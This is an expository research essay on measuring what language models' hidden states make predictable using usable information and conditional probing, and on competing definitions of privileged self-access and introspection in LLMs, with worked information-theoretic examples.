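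Voita and Titov repeated the random-tag experiment. At ELMo's input layer, which ignores context, a network probe got 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, but the real tags took 173 kilobits to send and the random ones took 302. At the next layer up, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515. They also tried ten probe designs at the input layer. Accuracy was higher on the random tags for eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter message for all ten. A different code, which directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights, gave similar results.

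Description length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another of their part-of-speech experiments, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on a version with random weights above the input layer, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

The method addresses part of Finzi and colleagues' complaint that usable information ignores how hard it is to find a predictor, but it measures that difficulty in labelled examples, not computing time. *Conditional probing* points out that researchers still have to choose what kind of probe Alice and Bob will train. A short message also doesn't show how much the model contributed, because the labels might have been just as easy to send using the original text.

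### Three boxes

John Hewitt, who co-wrote both the control-task paper and *Conditional probing*, gives his own answer in a blog post, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. He imagines three boxes that take in satisfiability problems. Each problem lists conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solution assigns values that meet them all. Checking a proposed solution is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that always finds one.

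The gold box prints a solution whenever there is one. The "unk" box prints one too, but as a string of the words "blep" and "fren". A coin toss before the box was built decided which word means true, and nobody told you the result. The "id" box prints a unique serial number for each problem.

The serial number identifies the problem, so it has as much Shannon information about the solution as the problem does, but it doesn't help you find the solution. The unk box's output is almost as useful as the gold box's, because you could try both readings of the code on a problem or two to see which works. Hewitt's intuition is that the gold and unk boxes know about satisfiability and the id box doesn't. He concludes that a system knows "exactly what it makes easier to predict".

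Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, in that the network has already done most of the computation and a probe only has to translate the result. This is a thin notion of knowledge because, as he acknowledges, a book would also count as knowing what is in it.

### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

Whether something is easier to predict depends on what you had before. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the usual worry about parts of speech, which is that a probe may be reading the identity of the word and not its grammatical category. Researchers therefore often train a second probe on a baseline $B$, such as a representation of the word without its context, and compare it with the probe on the hidden states $R$. Hewitt calls this baselined probing:

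$$\mathrm{Perf}(R) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

"Perf" is the probe's performance by whatever measure the researcher prefers. Hewitt gives an example in which baselined probing goes wrong. A sentence uses "record" as both a noun and a verb. A baseline given only the word itself assigns both uses the same tag, and tags 75% of the words in the sentence correctly. Suppose a representation encodes the part of speech only when a word isn't used in its most common way, and is blank otherwise. A probe on that representation gets 25%. Baselined probing therefore gives it a score of −50 points, although it contains the information that the baseline lacks.

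Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([R;B]) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

The notation $[R;B]$ means the two lists of numbers joined end to end. The combined probe can use the baseline for ordinary words and the representation for the exception. It gets 100%, so the score is +25 points.

*Conditional probing* turns this into a measure of usable information. Each predictor $f$ in the family now takes two inputs, and a constant such as a list of zeros stands in for $R$ when the predictor doesn't have it:

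$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(B,0)(Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(B,R)(Y)\right]$$

Conditional usable information is the difference between them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y\mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,R)$$

The family must satisfy a version of optional ignorance for several inputs. If it can make a forecast with $R$ held constant, it must also be able to make that forecast while $R$ varies. A linear probe can do this by giving $R$ a weight of zero, but a network whose first layer mixes $B$ and $R$ in fixed, random proportions generally can't. When the family meets this condition, conditional usable information is never negative.

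Measured in log loss, baselined probing estimates $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R)$. Subtracting this from the conditional version gives

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid B,R) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B\to Y\mid R) \;\ge\; 0$$

So the conditional score is always at least as high as the baselined score, and the difference is how much the baseline would add to the representation. In the "record" example, that difference is 75 points of accuracy. The two scores can also differ when neither the baseline nor the representation is useful alone. If they are the two coin tosses from the earlier XOR example, baselined probing with a small network gives 0 bits, and conditional probing gives 1.

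If you can compute the baseline from the hidden state, it adds no Shannon information to the hidden state, so subtracting the baseline's score gives the same result as conditioning on the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues relied on this when they interpreted BERT's advantage over fastText. With limited probes, the two results can differ, and the score after subtraction can be negative even when the hidden states add usable information to the baseline.

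*Conditional probing* used the new measure to revisit the two layers of ELMo. With linear probes and a coarser set of 17 tags, the scores baselined against the input layer were 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional scores were 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the second layer's apparent deficit came from losing easy access to information that was already in the input layer. RoBERTa, a 12-layer successor to BERT, showed a similar pattern. The loss of a probe on the hidden state alone rose from 0.117 bits at layer 4 to 0.126 at layer 7, but with the input layer added, the loss was 0.109 bits at both layers.

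Differences this small could be due to estimation error. When the same researchers probed ELMo's first layer for whether a sentence was positive or negative, they estimated a conditional score of 0.17 bits and a baselined score of 0.18. By the inequality above, the true conditional score can't be lower than the true baselined score, so at least one of the estimates must have been off by around a hundredth of a bit.

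### Information that the model doesn't use

A probe might find information that has no effect on what the model does. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports trials in which a model picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the model's final layer, just before the output, recovered the correct value in 74% of those trials, compared with about 2% for guessing.

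*Representation in large language models* (2025) says that for a hidden state to represent something, it must carry the information and the model must be able to exploit it. The paper treats probing as a simple test of both requirements. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) treats usable information as necessary for use but not sufficient, because a model may not use information that it could use. Whether usable information is even necessary depends on the family of probes, since a model's later layers aren't linear and might use information that a linear probe can't find.

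To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the hidden states and watch what the model does. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a sparse autoencoder to split each hidden state into features. They then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

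Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. The first effect is large partly because the researchers chose those features for their influence on the answer. The gap was narrower on statements they hadn't used for the rankings, where removing the shared features changed 12% of answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%. The better evidence is that removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading much more than removing the shared features did, while changing fewer answers.

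Such failures could mean that the model doesn't use the information, or that the probe found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) distinguishes these explanations by probing Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people. Earlier work had shown that moving this model's hidden states along a certain direction changes the years it gives, so if moving them along a probe's direction has no effect, the probe found the wrong direction. The paper argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to favour features that don't work for steering.

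Hewitt replies that he wants to measure what information the hidden states make available, whether or not the model uses it. Developers adapt a network for many tasks and build it into larger systems, so information that the original model ignores may matter later. This is a good reply if someone else will use the hidden states, but it is weaker for self-knowledge, since a probe could show that a model's hidden states predict its mistakes even if that information never affects its answers.

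Almudévar and Ortega's work on stitching offers a way to bring the family closer to what a network can use. In stitching, researchers use a small adaptor to connect one network's hidden states to the part of another network that produces the answer. Any extra loss from stitching is a form of conditional usable information. The family here consists of the second network's answering part, with or without one of the permitted adaptors. This shows what a real network could do with translated hidden states, but not how the first network uses them.

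### Would a better probe make the model know more?

The other objection Hewitt considers is that his definition makes a model's knowledge depend on which probes we have. If someone invents a better probe, the model will seem to know more, although the model itself hasn't changed.

Hewitt gives two replies. One is to accept this, since he has defined knowledge by what we can extract. The other is that the better probe was possible before anyone found it, so today's result is only a lower bound on what the model knows.

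The lower bound holds for $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y)$ if the family includes the best forecast without evidence. Enlarging the family then can't raise the loss with $R$, so the usable information can't fall. The bound doesn't hold for conditional usable information, because a larger family can also lower the loss with the baseline alone. In the XOR example, adding a precomputed answer to the two coin tosses provides 1 bit for a linear predictor but nothing for a small network. A stronger probe can therefore make a model appear to have less information beyond the baseline.

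Hewitt's thesis is about what a system makes *easier* to predict, which is a comparison, so a claim that hidden states add 0.2 bits is meaningful only with the baseline and the family specified. *Conditional probing* deliberately leaves open which family is correct and treats the choice as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property.

### The prompt that produced the probe

A probe's result also depends on the text that produced the hidden states. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones. Such a probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and earlier researchers had suggested that one direction might mark truth quite generally. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly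 perfect on new sentences of that kind but wrong nearly every time on sentences containing "not". This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct also changed the probe's direction considerably.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports a stronger dependence on the prompt in probes for whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers build these probes by taking the difference between the average hidden states for prompts that announce a test and for prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Two directions built from the same pair with different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Directions from different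 pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The wording also changed the conclusions. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between model size and the probe's score. Changing only the ordinary-use wording shifted the correlation to −0.82. Differences between these four models accounted for just 0.8% of the variation in the scores. The exact numbers were different in two other model families, but differences between models accounted for little of the variation there too.

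Noël also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task by scrambling the labels that gave the direction its meaning. The resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of another researcher's published scores for the same models. The test set's wording may partly explain this, since a classifier that only counted words separated the two classes almost perfectly. Noël criticizes the measurement and doesn't claim that models fail to represent being tested.

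Usable information is defined for a particular population of inputs, and changing the prompt changes the population. Hidden states can have a lot of usable information about a property under each of two wordings even if no single linear probe works for both. Testing more questions with the same wording doesn't reveal whether a probe works for other wordings. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, while current practice is to use one.

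## Who counts as the outside observer?

Conditional usable information is measured against a baseline, which for privileged access is whatever the outside observer has. Changing the observer can reverse the conclusion about whether a model has privileged access. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about their own internal workings. Some language models have layers that contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Suppose someone asks a model with 256 experts per layer which one layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". An observer who has only the text can do little better than guess, with a 1 in 256 chance of being right. An observer who has the weights can run the model as far as layer 17 and read off the correct answer, using less computation than the model needs to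 reply. A model that got half of these questions right would look highly privileged compared with the first observer, but it would do worse than the second.

Geiping remarks that the outside observer is harder to define precisely for "digital, replicable entities" than for humans. Researchers have handled this difficulty in very different ways, and one pair left the observer out.

### A causal link without an observer

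Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose what they call a lightweight definition of introspection. It counts a model's report about itself as introspective if the report accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report.

In one of their two cases, Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. They conclude that the description most likely imitates what human writers say about their work, so it isn't introspective.

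In the other case, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". Gemini can't read the setting directly, but the setting affected the sentence's style, and Gemini inferred the answer from that style. Comșa and Shanahan consider the report introspective because of this causal chain.

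They also point out that any other language model could take over the conversation and continue as if it had written what came before. They worry that this leaves unclear whether a single entity is introspecting, so they ask for the sentence and the judgement in one reply. But if another model could take over the conversation, it could also read the elephant sentence and reason about it in the same way.

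Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this disqualifies the example. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. If the person reads it and correctly says that they have a fever, their body temperature has caused an accurate report, so the lightweight definition would count this as introspection, though intuitively it isn't. Song and colleagues also object on practical grounds that if an outside evaluator could produce the same report by the same method, asking the model is no better than asking the evaluator.

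On their own definition, a model introspects when it has a process for learning about its internal states that is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. They assume the third party has no "special knowledge of the situation". The model's process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. Running the same program on worse hardware doesn't count as more computation. They would also be willing to exclude knowledge of very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron, from introspection, even if the model had a shortcut to them.

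### The temperature study

Song and colleagues then repeated the temperature experiment with more prompts. The Gemini versions that Comșa and Shanahan had used were no longer available, so in June 2025 Song's team tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked each model for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or simply a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). The model then had to reflect on its temperature and finish with "high" or "low". They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for a total of 567 runs per model.

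All four models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one. Three of the four also answered "high" more often for the fictional creatures than for elephants. The answers therefore depended heavily on what the prompt had asked for.

A follow-up study compared the models' judgements of themselves with their judgements of each other. It used the sentences from temperatures of 0.5 and below or 1.5 and above, and scored three kinds of judgement:

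- **Self-reflection:** the model's own answer just after it wrote the sentence.
- **Within-model prediction:** the same model's answer when it saw the sentence in a new prompt, which said only that a language model had written it.
- **Across-model prediction:** a different model's answer to that new prompt.

The new prompt also included the sentence type and subject the writer had been asked for. Neither self-reflection nor prediction was more accurate than chance, and self-reflection was no more accurate than prediction by another model.

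This is evidence against privileged access to temperature, but such access was unlikely to begin with, since all the model's evidence about the setting is in the text. The model might still be able to use that evidence better than other models can. Its hidden states determine how probable it found each word, and a sentence full of words it found improbable suggests a high temperature. Another model has to rely on its own probabilities. If the four models could use this advantage, they should have judged their own sentences more accurately than each other's, and they didn't.

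Chance accuracy is also awkward for the lightweight definition, which requires the report to be accurate. Comșa and Shanahan say they weren't trying to measure how often Gemini was right. Song and colleagues accept that the temperature may have some causal influence on the reports but think it is too weak to make them reliable.

### What the observer can learn from

In *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, Binder, Chua and colleagues use a stronger model, M2, as the outside observer of the target model, M1. M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked and M2 doesn't, even though M2 has M1's training data and gets the same question. For example, M1 might correctly say that it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data included a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion, so M1 probably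 doesn't know this by introspection. M1 could know it by introspection if the data included no such feedback.

Binder and colleagues summarise this as access to facts that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively)" from the training data alone. A forum commenter objected that nothing could satisfy this, because the whole model is in a sense derived from its training data, and so is every fact about its output. The commenter suggested that Binder and colleagues might mean facts that can't be derived quickly, for example without training a new model.

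One reply is that training also involves chance, including the random starting weights. Geiping likewise suggests withholding the starting weights, the training data or its order from the observer. This blocks the derivation only for observers who don't have the finished weights, since anyone who has them doesn't need to reconstruct them. The commenter's own suggestion is more general, and it changes the claim from one about what can be derived to one about the resources needed to derive it.

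Binder and colleagues fine-tune M2 on examples of M1's behaviour instead of giving it all of M1's training data, and assume that this is roughly as good. It could be better, because the examples are much more relevant than billions of words of web text, or worse, because a few thousand examples can't determine everything M1 would do.

M2 can learn more from examples about some facts than about others. In the discussion of the post, one of its authors distinguishes noticing that a headache is starting from knowing that you tend to dislike violent films. A model may have no privileged access to facts of the second kind, because another model with the same observations could learn them. The author is more interested in current states, and in tendencies that another model could learn only from large, varied datasets that are hard to build.

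Researchers now often match the data exactly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the standard test as training the target and another model on identical data about the target. If the target does better, the difference can't come from the examples. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) instead ask other models the same questions without any fine-tuning, so the target could do better simply because the others know little about it.

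Even with matched data, one M2 is only one observer, and a different model or a better training method might succeed where it fails. Song and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the target to beat every process within the compute budget, but no experiment can try them all. A researcher can therefore refute a claim of privileged access by finding one method within that budget that does as well as the target, but can only support the claim gradually, as more methods fail.

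Even a very weak observer can refute a claim of privileged self-access. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. For one type of label, a linear probe did at least as well as the models, using only their initial representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. The models therefore didn't need access to their later hidden states to get those scores. If the probe had failed, we would have learned little, because a stronger observer might have succeeded with the same words.

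### One text or many

Aoki and colleagues limit the observer's evidence instead of its computation. They say a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity and the model can access it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. This definition is easy to apply, but it is also easy to meet when the observer sees few texts.

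Singh and colleagues make this point in a footnote about an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between things such as condos or refrigerators on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each of whom gave random weights to five attributes of the options. The training data contained 5,000 example choices but never the weights. When the researchers later asked the models how much they had weighted each attribute, the answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights actually driving their choices. Models without the fine-tuning couldn't guess the weights.

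The models gave these answers in a separate conversation from their choices, so they couldn't infer the weights by rereading those choices. An observer who sees only that conversation can't infer them either. But the researchers worked out the true weights by collecting many choices and fitting a regression, and any observer who can sample the model's choices could do the same. Singh and colleagues describe this access as privileged relative to an observer confined to a single context, but not relative to one who can sample behaviour. The sampling observer would beat the models, because the researchers scored the models' answers against the regression.

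Barez and colleagues' hypothesis of privileged access compares the model with the better-informed observer. They hypothesize that a model interpreting itself can access internal variables that "external behavioural analysis alone" can't reliably recover. That analysis could include a regression on thousands of sampled choices.

Another approach restricts how the target gets its answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, requires that the internal state influence the report without passing through the model's own sampled text. A model doesn't qualify if it realises from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it. In experiments that inserted concepts into a model's hidden states, Lindsey counted a success only if the model noticed the insertion before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it could have read the concept in its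 own output.

Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, considers this stricter than necessary. (The post is headed February 2024, but its citation entry says 2026, and it discusses Lindsey's work.) For example, a model might need to write a few words of reasoning before it can report on its last layers. Li would allow this as long as another model couldn't reconstruct the explanation from those words alone. For Li, a model has privileged access if it explains itself better than a second model can, when the second model has equal resources for training and answering and has access to the first model's inputs and outputs.

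### The copy problem

Song and colleagues let the third party prompt the target model. Their definition therefore excludes the elephant example, because a third party could ask for a sentence and judge its style with just as little computation. But a third party who can prompt the model can also ask it about itself.

Write $r(P)$ for the reliability of a process $P$ and $c(P)$ for its computational cost. A model's way of reporting on itself, $S$, is introspective on their definition if

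$$r(S) > r(P)\quad\text{for every third-party process } P \text{ with } c(P)\le c(S)$$

The third party could ask a copy of the model the same question, with the same preceding text, and repeat its answer. This process takes as much computation as $S$ and is equally reliable, so the inequality fails. The argument works for any question and any model, however good its self-knowledge is. Read literally, the definition implies that a model never introspects if others can copy and question it.

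Song and colleagues must be assuming that asking the model doesn't count as a way for a third party to get the information. Their example of real introspection is a model that infers its temperature from internal configurations that a third party could read only with a computationally intensive probe. If asking counted, the third party wouldn't need the probe. We make the same assumption about people. You can find out that a friend is hungry by asking, but that doesn't give you your friend's access to their hunger.

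Forbidding the observer from running the model at all would make too much count as privileged access. In the earlier example, a model is asked whether the river it would name begins with a letter from the first half of the alphabet. It could compute the name it would give, perhaps "Nile", and check the first letter before it writes anything. Binder and colleagues call this self-simulation and suggest that it may explain how models predict their own behaviour. An observer who can't run the model has no equivalent method, so the model would have privileged access to nearly everything it could work out by doing what it normally does.

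Commenters on Binder and colleagues' post made a similar complaint. In one example question, the model has to give the third letter of the response it would produce if asked for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. The sceptics said that a model can treat this as "What is the third letter of the next country?" If its answer would be Honduras, it can respond "n" without considering itself. One commenter gave the analogy of fitting linear and logistic regressions to each half of a dataset. The two linear models may well resemble each other more than they resemble the logistic ones, but that doesn't make linear regression introspective.

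Binder and colleagues reply that the model still has to work out its own answer and then a property of that answer, and that other models can't do this for it even after training on its behaviour. One of them adds that people also learn about their values by imagining what they would do in a dilemma. They grant that the mechanism may be simple, but think it fits their definition. Both sides could be right about what happens inside the model. They disagree about whether being the system that produces the answer is enough for privileged access, and the published definitions differ on this too:

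| Definition | What the observer gets | Does self-simulation count? |
|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | There is no observer | Yes, if the report is accurate and the state causes it |
| Binder and colleagues, as stated | The target's training data, and a stronger model | Yes, if the stronger model fails |
| Binder and colleagues, as tested | Examples of the target's behaviour | Yes, if the other model fails |
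| Aoki and colleagues | The input and output texts | Yes, if those texts don't give the answer away |
| Song and colleagues | Any process of equal or lower computational cost | No, if running the prompt is as cheap |
| Li | Equal resources, plus the target's inputs and outputs | No |

Li wants to exclude self-simulation because another model could run the same simulations on the target and get equally accurate explanations. Singh and colleagues count it as privileged because an observer can't recover the simulated response from the prompt, but they don't think privileged access is enough for introspection. Binder and colleagues' experiments could have the same results under both views.

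### Charging for queries

A possible fix is to let the observer run the target on ordinary prompts, count the computation against its budget, and forbid requests for self-reports. This rule combines Song and colleagues' budget with Li's access to inputs and outputs, though none of these definitions contains it in full. It should give sensible results on the cases so far.

It handles the river question well. If the output isn't random, running the prompt "Name a river" once gives the answer, and this takes no more work than asking the model the longer hypothetical question, so the model has no privileged access to this fact. The same is true of the elephant sentence, since the observer can ask for a sentence and judge it.

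Long outputs are different because producing one takes far more computation than answering a question about it. Suppose the question is whether a story that the model would write has a happy ending. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. If the prompt takes 50 tokens and the story 1,300, an observer who runs the model to get the story has to process 1,350 tokens, while a model that answers the question in one word processes about 51. An observer limited to the model's compute budget has to guess from other evidence instead. If the model still predicts the ending better than the observer does, its advantage doesn't come only from being able to run itself.

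Binder and colleagues' models struggled to predict their own behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. Under the repaired rule, we would therefore discount much of the success on short answers and look for privileged access in these longer tasks, where the evidence is weaker. Naphade and colleagues tried a more promising task of this kind, in which models had to predict immediately which side of an ethical dilemma they would choose after reasoning at length.

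Whether access counts as privileged can also depend on the observer's compute budget. Comșa and Shanahan mention a method for estimating a model's confidence that collects several answers to the same question and treats greater similarity among them as a sign of less uncertainty. An observer can do this with ordinary prompts, but ten answers take about ten times as much computation as one. The model's stated confidence might be more accurate than an observer's estimate from one answer but less accurate than an estimate from ten. Similarly, asking for the refrigerator buyers' weights takes one question, while estimating them takes many choices. Reporting the model's advantage at several budgets would be more informative than choosing one budget and saying whether access is privileged.

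The ban on self-reports is harder to define. "How confident are you that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" clearly requests one. "What is the probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" doesn't mention the model, but the answer may be the same number. If the ban covers only questions that mention the model, the observer can get around it by rewording them. If it covers every prompt whose answer reveals something about the model's state, it may rule out all ordinary prompts, since all of a model's answers depend on its states. A researcher could instead list the permitted prompts in advance. For the story, the list might contain only the request to write it. The result would then depend on the list, much as a probing result depends on the family of probes.

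Another problem is whether to count the target's original training towards its budget. If it counts, the observer gets the same enormous budget and can train a model from scratch, perhaps one almost identical to the target. If it doesn't, the target starts with an advantage that the observer has to make up. The usual compromise is to count only the extra training for the task and give both models the same amount. This seems reasonable when both start out as capable language models. It is less clear what equal training would mean for an observer that isn't a language model, such as a regression on sampled choices.

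The rule must also specify whether the observer can look inside the target while running it. Song and colleagues imagine a third party who needs a computationally demanding probe, but a trained linear probe needs only one run of the target and a small calculation. An observer with the weights can therefore get a reading with about as much compute as a self-report takes. Most of the effort goes into training the probe, which requires labelled examples of the fact in question. If the rule doesn't count the effort of obtaining those examples, a model has privileged access only to facts that it reports better than a linear probe can read them from its hidden states.

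## Can privileged access be written as a difference in usable information?

An observer can do worse than a model because it has less evidence or because it can do less computation on that evidence. The theory of usable information can represent the evidence as the input to a predictor and the limit on computation as the predictive family. No published paper seems to define privileged access this way, but the parts of such a definition already exist and can be combined.

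Let $Y$ be a fact about the target model, $S$ the target's hidden states, $R$ the target's report when someone asks it about $Y$, and $E$ the observer's evidence. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the family of predictors that may read the hidden states or the report, and $\mathcal{W}$ the family that the observer may use. Call $I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y)$ the internal information, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y)$ the reported information and $I_{\mathcal{W}}(E\to Y)$ the observer's information. There are then two privileged-access gaps:

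$$G_{\text{internal}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(E\to Y), \qquad G_{\text{reported}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(E\to Y)$$

A positive internal gap means that someone who reads the hidden states can predict $Y$ better than the observer can, but the model may be unable to report what those states reveal. The reported gap is closer to what people usually mean by self-knowledge, because it counts only the information in the model's answers.

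Hewitt's formula for baselined probing is the closest published one. It subtracts the usable information in a baseline from the usable information in a representation, using the same predictive family for both. The internal gap replaces the baseline with the observer's evidence and allows the observer a separate predictive family. Hewitt was studying what networks encode about language and didn't offer the formula as a test of self-knowledge.

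### A worked example

Suppose a model would write a happy ending for exactly half of a set of story prompts. $Y$ is whether the story for a given prompt would end happily, so it has 1 bit of entropy. A probe that reads the model's hidden states after the prompt predicts $Y$ correctly 90% of the time. The model itself, asked for a one-word prediction, is right 80% of the time. An observer who has the prompt and some of the model's old stories is right 75% of the time.

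Assume that each of these predictions is the best its family allows, and that each predictor is calibrated and equally confident every time. The probe always gives 90% to the ending it favours, and whoever reads the report always gives 80% to the ending the model names. A predictor that is right with frequency $p$ then has a loss equal to the entropy of a coin with that weighting, and its usable information is 1 bit minus this loss:

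| Source of the prediction | Right | Loss (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Model's report | 80% | 0.722 | 0.278 |
| Observer's evidence | 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |

The internal gap is 0.342 bits and the reported gap is 0.089 bits. The difference, 0.253 bits, is information that the probe extracts from the hidden states but the model's answer doesn't convey.

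The percentages alone don't determine these figures. A different observer might recognise half of the prompts, know for certain how those stories end, and have no idea about the rest. This observer would also be right 75% of the time but would have 0.5 bits of information. The reported gap would then be −0.222 bits, even though the model would still be right more often.

Experiments on self-knowledge rarely report bits, so this can be a problem in practice. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) trains the same kind of probe on a target model's own hidden states and on another model's, and calls the difference in performance the premium gap. The gap is measured in AUC, which is the chance that a probe scores a random question the target gets right above a random one the target gets wrong. AUC depends only on how a probe ranks the questions, so overconfidence doesn't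 affect it. But AUC also doesn't measure how much probability the probe put on the truth, so an AUC difference has no fixed value in bits.

Reported information can reach its maximum even when every report is false. If the model always named the wrong ending, a predictor could reverse its answers and be right every time, so the reported information would be 1 bit. Reported information therefore does not measure honesty, only what a listener could learn from the model's answers after studying its record.

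A listener who takes the model's stated confidence literally can do much worse. Suppose the model always reports 99% confidence but is right 80% of the time. A listener who adopts the 99% has an average log loss of 1.34 bits per story, 0.34 more than someone who ignores the model and always says 50%. A listener who has learned to treat "99% sure" as 80% gains 0.278 bits per story over that 50% baseline.

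### When the gap is just a difference in loss

In the worked example, you can skip the information column and subtract the losses: 0.811 − 0.469 is also 0.342. This shortcut isn't always valid. Writing out the definition of usable information gives

$$G_{\text{internal}} = \big[H_{\mathcal{W}}(Y\mid E) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid S)\big] + \big[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{W}}(Y)\big]$$

The first bracket is the difference in loss between the two families with evidence, and the second is the difference without it. The second is zero only if the two families predict equally well without evidence. The same holds for the reported gap, with $R$ in place of $S$.

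Suppose the predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can only give probabilities of 1%, 50% or 99%. For the earlier model that answers 90% of questions correctly, their best prediction without evidence is 99%, which loses 0.68 bits. The observer's family has no such restriction, so it can predict 90% and lose 0.47. If both sides get their loss down to 0.30 bits once they have their evidence, they predict equally well, but the usable information is 0.38 bits for the target's side and 0.17 for the observer. The gap of 0.21 bits comes entirely from $\mathcal{V}$'s higher loss without evidence.

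Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly require that two families being compared both be able to model the overall frequencies of the labels. The rest of the argument assumes that both can.

### Evidence and computation

A gap of 0.342 bits doesn't reveal why the observer did worse. To find out, we need a third figure: how much usable information the observer's evidence would have for the target's family, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to Y)$. Subtracting this figure and adding it back splits the gap in two:

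$$G_{\text{internal}} = \underbrace{I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to Y)}_{\text{evidence}} + \underbrace{I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(E\to Y)}_{\text{computation}}$$

The evidence part of the gap is the difference in usable information between two inputs for the same predictor family, and the computation part is the difference between two families given the same input. In the story example, suppose the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ would be right 85% of the time with the observer's evidence. That accuracy corresponds to 0.390 bits of usable information, so 0.141 bits of the gap come from evidence and 0.201 from computation. The observer could close more than half of the gap by making better use of the evidence it already has.

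Writing privileged access as a difference in usable information requires the same family of predictors to accept hidden states in one case and the observer's evidence in the other. The two-input predictors from *Conditional probing* can do this.

The sizes of the two parts depend on the order in which we make the comparisons. We could just as well have started by giving the hidden states to the observer's family:

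$$G_{\text{internal}} = \underbrace{I_{\mathcal{V}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(S\to Y)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{I_{\mathcal{W}}(S\to Y) - I_{\mathcal{W}}(E\to Y)}_{\text{evidence}}$$

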